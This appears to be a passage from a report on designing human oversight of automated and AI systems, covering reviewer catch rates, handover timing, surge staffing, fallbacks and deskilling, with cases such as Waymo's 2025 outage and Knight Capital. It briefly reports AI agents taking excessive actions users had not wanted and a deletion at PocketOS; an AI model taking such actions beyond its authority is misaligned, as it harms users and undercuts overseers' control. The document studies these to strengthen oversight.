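These arguments are strong against any system whose safety depends on a reviewer's sign-off, but weaker against review in general, since Yan's participants blocked more than half of the excessive actions. They also apply mainly to catching errors, which is only one purpose of review.

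Accountability is another reason for human review. If an insurer refuses a claim, someone with authority should be able to give the claimant the reasons and change the practice if they are bad. Review also makes appeals possible. If a claimant writes that the photographs in her file show the neighbour's roof, the handler who reads her letter can correct an error that a reviewer would probably have missed when the file looked complete. Appeals should therefore not be abolished just because reviewers catch few errors before decisions go out.

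Neither purpose justifies having a handler sign 40 refusals an hour. She can't explain decisions she had no time to examine, and Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can turn overseers into scapegoats. An insurer with a poor catch rate should keep its appeals process and a manager who answers for the system, but it shouldn't present the handler's signatures as protection against errors. Any insurer that wants to justify its system by pointing to human review should first measure how well that review works.

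### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to improve oversight, but the evidence for them is uneven. One way is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this, including reviewing actions in batches, because people cannot approve every action an agent takes during long tasks.

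Reducing the number of requests is not enough to make reviewers catch errors. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed a type of action, forbade it or made the agent ask. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when every action needed approval. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

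Larger decisions can also be difficult to review, as more than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found with large code changes. Developers who compared the old and new code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people review better when they can see what will change. The insurer's agent could combine the letter, the repair booking and the payment for one claim into a single request, with the photographs and invoice beside it. A batch of 50 unrelated payments would be much harder to judge.

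The timing of a batch also matters. Participants in the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) usually dealt with an agent's error by reading its history from the beginning. They wanted checkpoints during the task as well as at the end. For the insurer, a sensible checkpoint is after the agent gathers the evidence and before it books the repair.

Another remedy is to have the handler examine the file and record a decision of full payment, part payment or refusal before seeing the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because seeing an answer first can influence a person's judgement, a tendency called anchoring. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. This method requires a full review of each claim, so it suits the 200 most doubtful claims better than thousands of routine ones.

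Hiding the AI's answer permanently can lead reviewers to miss problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its output when it was uncertain. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. If the handler sees the AI's answer after committing to her own, she can reconsider when the two differ.

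The evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks is less direct. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% is a reason to limit long sessions, but it doesn't show that a break or a different task would restore their attention. An insurer can test this by comparing handlers who switch tasks every hour with those who review all morning. It would need about 100 known errors in each group to reliably detect a difference as large as 17% versus 5%, and about 350 in each to detect a difference between 70% and 60%.

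### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The insurer can plant those known errors. It takes claims whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong decision to each, and mixes them with ordinary reviews. The share that handlers correct is an estimate of the catch rate. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, with one planted command per session.

Suppose handlers review 1,000 claims a day and the insurer adds 10 planted errors. After ten working days, it has spent €500 on 100 extra reviews, and the handlers have caught 70 of the errors. The true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where p is the measured rate, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96:

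(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, this becomes (0.719 ± 0.092) / 1.038, or about 60% to 78%.

This is precise enough to set the insurer's threshold, which would be 4.1% at the lower end of the interval and 3.2% at the upper end. Either way, claims with a 5% chance of error should go to review and claims with a 2% chance should not. But it is not precise enough to compare individual handlers. If 20 people share the 100 planted errors, each sees about five, and the difference between catching three and four means very little.

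When an insurer tests its reviewers by planting errors in the AI's decisions, the result depends on how closely those errors resemble real ones. A refusal that cites a car policy clause in a claim about a burst pipe is easy to catch and would make the reviewers look better than they are. The insurer can instead use errors from reopened files and upheld complaints, although these include only mistakes that somebody eventually found. The test should also include correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejected every decision would catch every planted error. Software must keep the planted decisions from reaching claimants or triggering payments.

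Handlers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not which claims contain them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a signal that a handler needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure. A handler who fears for her job may look for signs that a claim contains a planted error instead of examining the roof. The insurer can reduce this risk by reporting results for the whole team and, when the catch rate falls, changing the workload or the review screen first.

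## Handing over in time and with enough people

A reviewer who could spot an error still has to get to it before it does harm. The system must detect that it needs a person, the message must reach her, she must understand the situation, and she must act. A handover works only if

detection + notification + understanding + action < time until harm.

Every entry on the intervention list gives a time allowed, and designers can use this condition to check whether that time is realistic.

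### A car and an overnight agent

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, while the person in the driver's seat reads. Its sensors detect a closed lane 300 metres ahead, which is ten seconds away. The car needs 0.5 seconds to recognise the closure, and the alarm needs 1 second to get her attention. She then takes 4 seconds to look up and understand the road, and 3 seconds to change lanes. That adds up to 8.5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare. If she is absorbed in a film and needs 7 seconds to understand the road, the total is 11.5 seconds and the handover comes too late.

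The car can't wait the full ten seconds for the driver, because it also needs time to stop if she doesn't respond. Braking from 30 metres a second at 4 m/s² takes 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres, so the car must start braking 6.25 seconds after the closure comes into view. The reader takes control before then, after 5.5 seconds. The film viewer would take 8.5 seconds, so the car should already be braking when she does.

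Driving more slowly gives her more time. At 72 km/h the car needs only 50 metres to stop, and it can wait 12.5 seconds for an answer, twice as long as before.

Handing over in time is easier for an agent that can pause. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the insurer's agent has a €700 repair bill to pay, which is above its €500 limit, and the repair firm will hold the appointment until noon. The agent detects the problem at once, but its message waits until a handler arrives at 8 a.m. She needs six minutes to review the bill and one to release the payment. The whole process takes 6 hours and 7 minutes of the 10 hours available.

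Pausing helps only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. If a claimant writes at 2 a.m. that water is coming through the ceiling, waiting six hours until 8 a.m. is far too long, and the insurer needs either someone on call or a default that sends a plumber. Paused cases also pile up. If 40 are waiting at 8 a.m., a single handler needs four hours to review them and finishes at noon, as the appointment lapses. Some actions, such as the deletion at PocketOS, leave no time to intervene, so a person needs to confirm them first.

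### The hardest moments with the least practice

People take longer to understand a situation if they have not been doing the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest moments without the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Between those moments they have to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and people cannot stay attentive to that for long.

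Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time. She concluded that the automated systems that least often need human intervention may need the greatest investment in operator training, which is awkward for a company that automates to save money on staff.

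On 1 June 2009, for example, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, and two pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings, which they had not trained to do. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

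The speed readings had recovered within about a minute, and French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall. The pilots had time to act at first but did not understand the situation soon enough to use it. Poor practice contributed, but so did other factors, such as a stall warning that stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the right response seem wrong.

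An insurer can keep its handlers in practice by having each decide some claims from start to finish every week, including types that the system normally decides. Twenty claims take two hours. The insurer can also use the replay of the last big storm, with which it tested its hazard analysis, as a yearly exercise.

### Handover in automated driving

Engineers classify automated driving by whether the system relies on a person to take over. On the scale published by SAE International, an engineering association, Level 3 systems do, while Level 4 and 5 systems must operate without relying on anyone to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) describes the Level 3 user as qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to requests to intervene and to obvious failures. Its *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a Level 3 system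 for motorway congestion that encounters emergency workers directing traffic off at an exit after a crash. The system asks the person to intervene, and she drives the car off the motorway.

How long a fallback user needs to take over depends on what the manufacturer lets her do while the system is driving. *Fallback user* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, requires the user to be able to intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". A manufacturer that allows films therefore has to plan for a longer handover than one that allows only conversation.

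On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved its first regulations for fully automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes their requirements for handover. The regulations separate driving features that need a fallback user from those that do not. A feature that needs one must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, so that there is no moment when neither is driving. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, called a mitigated risk condition. Vehicles must also record data about safety-related events.

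Checking readiness is difficult because a car can detect where someone looks but not what she has understood. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to specify which areas matter for driving: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, looking at one of them might be enough. But the car could not determine from a glance at the windscreen whether the user had noticed the closed lane.

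The regulations rely more on a safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument that its vehicle is safe. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe this approach and record late amendments to the fallback requirements. The approach suits handover because no single handover time fits every road and activity, but the result depends on how critically the authorities examine each manufacturer's argument.

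Countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law, while UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. However, a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives participating countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it enters into force when that period ends, in late January 2027.

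### When people took over Alibaba's customer chats

An AI customer service agent often has minutes to hand over to a human, rather than the seconds a car has, but that time can still be wasted. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied handovers on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI agent there handled chats about standard problems, while a worker supervised each chat and could take over at any time. Software also monitored the chats and called in the worker when a request was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation).

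In August 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 workers. It randomly assigned 302 to supervise an AI agent while still handling non-standard chats, and the other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were standard enough for the agent.

On those standard chats, customers served by workers with AI gave ratings 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, although the chats were about 15% shorter. The main analysis found no clear change in how many customers came back with the same problem within seven days, but an analysis by hour found an increase.

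Wang and colleagues sorted the agent's 11,069 chats by how they went and matched each to a similar chat that a person had handled alone, to see where the ratings fell. The table compares the agent's chats with the matched ones.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
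| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Wang and colleagues give the changes in length as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%, but these are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

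When a worker took over because a request was too hard for the agent, the customer ended up about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. After an emotional escalation, the worker usually could not repair the damage. These escalations came later in the chat, after several useless exchanges. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and the ratings fell less.

The workers also seem to have put less effort into chats they took over late. After an emotional escalation they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other escalated chats. They asked for less information, offered fewer solutions and took less initiative, though they showed as much empathy. A language model scored these qualities, and its scores agreed well with those of two human assistants on a sample of 500 chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers hold back when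 a chat seems unlikely to be saved. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus only on chats that the agent could not handle. Alibaba paid for the others by volume, so workers earned nothing extra for the additional time an angry customer took.

The difference in effort is small, however, about one message in ten. Workers also wrote a smaller share of the exchanges after emotional escalations (43%, versus 65% after technical ones), but this is partly because the agent had already written so much before they arrived.

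The evidence about timing is weaker than the evidence about the agent's overall effect, because Alibaba randomised who worked with the agent but not when people took over. The software picked out frustrated customers, while the comparison chats were matched on features such as the type of problem and the customer's history, which are weak predictors of how angry someone will become. Some of the frustrated customers might have given a person a poor rating too. Workers who stepped in early may have chosen chats they thought they could save. Only about 17% of all chats received a rating, and the result for emotional escalations is based on 446 rated chats, including the comparison chats. Customers also gave low ratings when nobody intervened, even though their problems were solved as often as usual, so some of the dissatisfaction was probably with the agent's manner rather than a late handover.

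Alibaba could settle the question by randomly varying how soon the software calls in a worker. Until someone runs that test, an earlier trigger is a sensible choice for an insurer, since a claimant who has already explained her leaking roof three times is unlikely to calm down if she has to explain it again. The software could hand over the chat when a customer repeats a question or asks for a person, without waiting for angry words. Earlier handovers will send more chats to staff, so the insurer has to employ enough people to handle them.

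The experiment also bears on who should supervise. Treated workers got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled alone (0.09 points), apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. Wang and colleagues point out that full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner but would lose touch with the work and spend their days with angry customers. Bainbridge's argument about practice also supports having supervisors handle some chats themselves.

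### What a handover message must contain

A worker who takes over a chat can scroll back through it, but that leaves her less time to help. A good message shortens the understanding step. The insurer's agent might send the following message about the €700 repair bill.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision needed | Approve or refuse a €700 payment to a roofer |
| The reason for the handover | The payment is above the agent's €500 limit |
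| The deadline and the default | Noon today; after that the appointment lapses and the agent looks for another roofer |
| What the system has already done | It booked the repair for Thursday and told the claimant; the insurer can still cancel |
| The evidence, and what is missing | An invoice and two photographs, neither of them dated |
| The situation of the person affected | Rain is coming in, and she has written three times |
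| The available actions | Approve, refuse, ask for dated photographs, or pay for a temporary cover first |
| Who has control | The agent does nothing more on this claim until the handler returns it |

The last line prevents the handler from refusing the payment while the agent is telling the claimant that the roofer is on his way. The line about missing evidence is easy to leave out, because software can list the files it has more easily than the ones it should have. The message doesn't include a recommendation, to avoid anchoring the handler.

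A driver has no time to take in eight items. The car's message has to be a sound and an instruction to take the wheel, and the driver must get everything else from the road and the dashboard. The insurer can test its message by giving it to a handler who has never seen the claim and checking whether she reaches a good decision within six minutes.

### Staffing for a surge

Even a perfect message is useless until someone reads it. Suppose the insurer's systems refer 800 cases a day and each takes six minutes to review, which adds up to 80 hours of work. Thirteen reviewers on eight-hour days supply 104 hours, so they are busy about 77% of the time. That looks comfortable, because the rest can still finish if two are ill.

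Then a storm, a policy rewrite or a faulty update raises the referrals to 4,000 in one day. The reviewers clear 1,040, leaving 2,960 waiting. With 800 new cases arriving on each following day, the backlog shrinks by only 240 a day and lasts until the thirteenth working day after the surge. If the reviewers work in order of arrival, an ordinary claim that arrives the morning after the surge waits almost three days for a person.

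The monthly report would hardly show this. Over 20 working days with one surge, referrals average 960 a day, or 92% of capacity. A manager who sees only that figure will conclude that the team is busy but large enough.

The usual statistics are misleading too, because they treat the cases as independent. If each of 10,000 claims had its own separate 8% chance of referral, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 27. It would almost always fall between 720 and 880 and practically never exceed 1,040. But a storm makes thousands of claims unusual at once, and other shared causes have the same effect. The insurer should therefore base its staffing on how many referrals each cause on its intervention list could produce in a day.

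Employing enough people for the worst day is expensive. Clearing 4,000 cases in a day takes 50 reviewers, who would be busy only 20% of the time on a normal day. Asking 13 people to work faster is worse, because 94 seconds per case is too little for a proper review. The insurer can instead train staff from other departments to help for a few days and decide similar cases together, as the head of property claims does when she puts a district on hold.

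The software can also reorder the queue. Suppose 250 of the 4,000 cases concern homes without heating or water, which have a two-hour limit on the intervention list. If the software puts these first, 13 reviewers finish them in just under two hours. If the reviewers took all cases in order of arrival, the last of these 250 could wait almost three working days.

The queue needs its own trigger. Thirteen reviewers clear 130 cases an hour, so once 260 are waiting, a new case will miss a two-hour limit. On the surge day, with 500 cases arriving every hour, the queue reaches that length after about 42 minutes. An alarm at that point, or preferably earlier, lets a manager call in help or switch to the fallback before thousands of people are waiting.

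### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a surge of this kind stopped driverless Waymo taxis in the streets of San Francisco, where the company ran hundreds of them. A fire at a substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, and traffic lights were out across whole districts.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes first requests confirmation from a person at the company that its choice is safe. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Answers came late, and the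 waiting cars added to the congestion.

Videos showed some cars at junctions with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment as he tried to leave for the airport. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

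Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, but invented figures show how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait five minutes at its junction. Each stopped car can also block others, so the backlog can create new requests, which a backlog of insurance claims normally doesn't do.

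Waymo says it is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promises to improve its emergency procedures, co-ordinate further with the city and update its training for first responders, of whom it had already trained more than 25,000. The first change is a good way to prevent requests from many cars at once when the cause is a power cut, but it also means that the cars will cross more dark junctions without a person's confirmation. An earthquake or a flood could cause every car to send a request at once for a different reason, and Waymo does not list a larger team of assistants among its changes.

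Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the outage an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as trouble began. The head of the Teamsters union in California, whose members include truck drivers, took the outage as proof that driverless vehicles are premature. The union has an interest in that conclusion, but the city's transport and fire officials had also reported dozens of stalled robotaxis before California approved the commercial service in 2023.

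In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith offered several possible explanations before Waymo published its own. The outage might have cut the wireless link to the assistants, or the cars might have rejected their advice. He also suspected that robotaxi companies have poor systems for ranking, queuing and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, though it leaves out how the company ranked the requests. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants may have needed to free certain cars first. Software that treats each car separately would not work out that order.

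Smith also questions whether stopping in a lane should count as a safe response. He argues that a car that waits for help by pausing in live traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 because it still depends on a person. Waymo had planned what each car should do when in doubt, and the result was acceptable for one car at one junction but not for many cars at once in a city without traffic lights.

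### California's rules

Four months later, on 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles, some of which take effect in stages. The rules, announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to respond within 30 seconds when first responders such as firefighters or police officers contact them, for instance because a car is blocking a fire engine. This limit does not apply when a car requests help from its own company, so a company could meet it while its cars waited much longer for an assistant.

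Local emergency officials may also declare a zone off limits. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no more of its cars may enter. In December, such an order might have cleared the cars from the worst streets sooner, but a car stuck behind four others can't leave quickly.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the legal text of the state's rules on self-driving cars, defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage, and a remote driver as someone who steers or brakes it in real time. A company that wants to test or run cars without a driver must describe its remote operations in its safety case, including what triggers a request for help, how long responses take, what data the assistant sees and how that data helps the assistant understand the scene. The company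 must also report the average and the longest delay in the connection, with evidence that its operations can cope with those delays.

These are the right questions for the time condition because they cover detection, notification and understanding. But the definition of a safety case includes response times without setting a maximum, and it does not specifically cover how they change when hundreds of cars request help at once. A company could report a ten-second average from ordinary days and still have a system that fails in a blackout. The department should ask for the response time in the worst hour the company has planned for, along with the number of assistants on duty.

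Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations, and these reports could reveal such failures afterwards. However, the California DMV definition counts a stop in a traffic lane only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The definition therefore appears to exclude a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, then drives on by itself once an assistant confirms that it may cross.

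## Arranging a fallback and deciding who takes charge

If nobody takes over in time, or the system has failed, something else has to do the work. The insurer has five choices, and each is safe only under certain conditions.

| Choice | Example at the insurer | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced function | The system keeps deciding windscreen claims, while roof claims go to people | Someone has evidence that the fault does not affect the part still running |
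| A simpler system | Fixed rules pay small windscreen bills from approved repair firms | The simpler system does not depend on whatever failed, and someone has tested it recently |
| Manual work | Handlers decide the urgent claims | Enough practised people have the files they need, and the other claims can wait |
| Reversal of recent actions | The insurer cancels the last hour's payments or goes back to last week's software | Someone has checked that the earlier state works, and nobody has yet relied on the actions |
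| Full stop | The insurer decides and pays nothing | Nothing gets worse while everything waits |

The insurer can combine these choices. If the claims system fails, fixed rules can handle 5,000 windscreen claims a day while the 13 reviewers decide the 1,040 most urgent of the other claims, leaving nearly 4,000 waiting. The rules get 2% of the windscreen claims wrong, compared with 0.5% for the main system, so these errors cost €20,000 a day instead of €5,000. The insurer can accept that for a few days but not for months. However, if the fixed rules use the same policy database as the main system, a broken connection to it stops both.

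A full stop can harm people who depend on the system, even when it seems the most cautious choice. Hospitals have seen this when their electronic patient records fail. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US government's office for health information technology, lists documented hazards of losing access to records, including medication errors, unavailable scans, late follow-up of tests and cancelled procedures. If a fault makes the system show the wrong allergies for some patients, switching it off keeps doctors from acting on the wrong entries but also hides the correct ones. A patient may then receive a drug that her record would have ruled out. Before it stops the system, the hospital therefore needs another way to see reliable records.

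### What a working fallback needs

A plan for handlers to take over is of little use if they can't open the files or don't know who is in charge. ONC's guide covers both problems, and most of its advice also applies to a claims office.

| Need | Practice for hospitals | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in charge | A written policy says when to declare a downtime and who leads on the clinical and technical sides | The head of property claims and a senior engineer, each with a deputy for nights and holidays |
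| Working tools | Each care area keeps enough paper forms for at least eight hours | A claim form and a way to pay that work without the AI system |
| Current data | Staff can read and print from a backup copy of the records, ideally updated at least hourly | A copy of open claims and policies that handlers can search |
| Communication | Staff can reach each other without the failed network, for example through a chain of mobile phone calls | A printed list of phone numbers |
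| Practice | The hospital holds an unannounced drill at least once a year | A morning without the claims system |
| Return to normal | Staff enter what they wrote on paper and reconcile it with the electronic record | Handlers enter every payment they made by hand before the system pays anyone |

The parts of a plan also have to fit together. ONC suggests that a large hospital have a backup site that can be running within eight hours, and that staff activate it within two hours of the main system failing. A hospital that took the full time for both steps would be without its system for ten hours, so an eight-hour supply of paper forms would run out.

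ONC based the guide on published evidence and expert consensus, and marked most of these practices "required", meaning federal rules mandate them. The label doesn't show how much harm a practice prevents, so a hospital still has to run its own drills to find out whether the plan works.

The person in charge needs the authority to stop the system without asking anyone, because she will usually have to act before she is sure. Suppose she sees the same repair bill paid four times in ten minutes. Stopping all payments for an hour would cost the insurer €3,000 in overtime and delays. If the fault is real, another hour of payments would cost €60,000. Stopping is worthwhile when

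chance of a real fault × €60,000 > €3,000, or chance of a real fault > 5%.

If the threshold for stopping the system is low, most stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who reprimands the operator after each false alarm teaches the operator to wait before stopping the system. The stop control should also work from outside the system, for example by blocking payments in the payment software, because a faulty system may not respond to a command to stop.

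Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping, since there is usually less urgency and more pressure to get back to normal. The insurer could require that engineers have found the cause and replayed the claims that went wrong, and that someone other than the engineer who made the repair approves the restart. Handlers would then thoroughly check the first 300 automatic decisions before they take effect, which takes 30 hours. At the normal error rate of 1%, they should find about three errors. Finding eight or more would be good reason to stop again, since the chance of finding that many is only about 1% at the normal error rate but about 90% if the rate has risen to 4%.

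The backlog can cause a second failure. If the insurer has no simpler system and its reviewers decide 1,040 claims a day by hand, about 27,000 claims are waiting after three days. The restarted system can process them quickly, but referring the usual 8% to people would create about 2,150 extra reviews. The reviewers can handle 240 extra a day, so catching up would take nine working days. The insurer should release the backlog gradually, with the urgent claims first.

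### Whether people can still do the work

Manual work is a fallback only while people remain good at it. The most direct evidence that they may lose their skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 observational study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for other factors,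 the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and it raises several objections to this study. The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, so detection may already have been falling, the patients may have differed, or the season may have affected detection. Three months in one country is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

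*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure than confirmed adenomas.

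| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically clear. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the Polish one. AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

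Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI during a period when they used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths, a habit that could carry over to examinations without AI.

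The Polish situation is more relevant to planning a fallback, although the study can't prove that AI caused the decline. In an outage, claims handlers who had the system's answers on Friday must work without them on Monday, with no time to readjust, and a temporary loss of skill matters most on that first day. The insurer can measure the loss by comparing handlers' decisions during an unannounced drill with the known outcomes. If they do worse than expected, it should give them more claims to decide from start to finish each week.

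### Knight Capital and the missing stop rule

On 1 August 2012, a fault in its trading software cost Knight Capital, a US broker, more than $460 million. The software was ordinary automation rather than AI, but Knight had no workable fallback and no rule for when to stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

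The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, Knight installed a new version but missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so when certain orders arrived, the old code started running. It no longer received the count of shares already traded, because Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

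Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, starting at about 8:01. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to any system that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If these grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

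No person could have responded that quickly, so only an automatic limit would have prevented most of the damage. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this software.

A person could still have limited the loss by disconnecting the software. Instead, the technology team looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new version from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. Nobody had checked that the earlier version worked before they went back to it. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

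US rules already required better controls. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker must have controls designed to block orders that would take it over preset credit or capital limits, that are outside set limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. These controls must act before an order reaches the market. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

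Knight's reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if this software malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of what the failure cost, so the penalty adds little to a firm's own reasons for installing a limit that works.

The insurer can copy the controls fairly directly. Its payment software can check that each payment matches an approved, unpaid claim, and stop all payments when the hourly total passes a fixed limit. An engineer should need a second person's approval to raise the limit during an incident.

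Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of a drill. After a weekend test of its recovery plan in October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed some controls on that desk's system, but the SEC criticised it for not considering whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

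### Handing over to people outside the organisation

Some situations need help from outside the organisation. If a claimant writes that water is running into her fuse box, the insurer's AI agent should tell her at once to keep away from it and call the emergency number. The agent should also alert a handler who can phone her. A claimant whose payment is late because of an outage instead needs to know how long the delay may last and whether she may arrange an emergency repair herself.

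A regulator needs to know what went wrong, who may be affected and what the organisation has done about it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to act on faults and pass on such information. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. The version of *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these duties the same starting dates as the Act's oversight duties.

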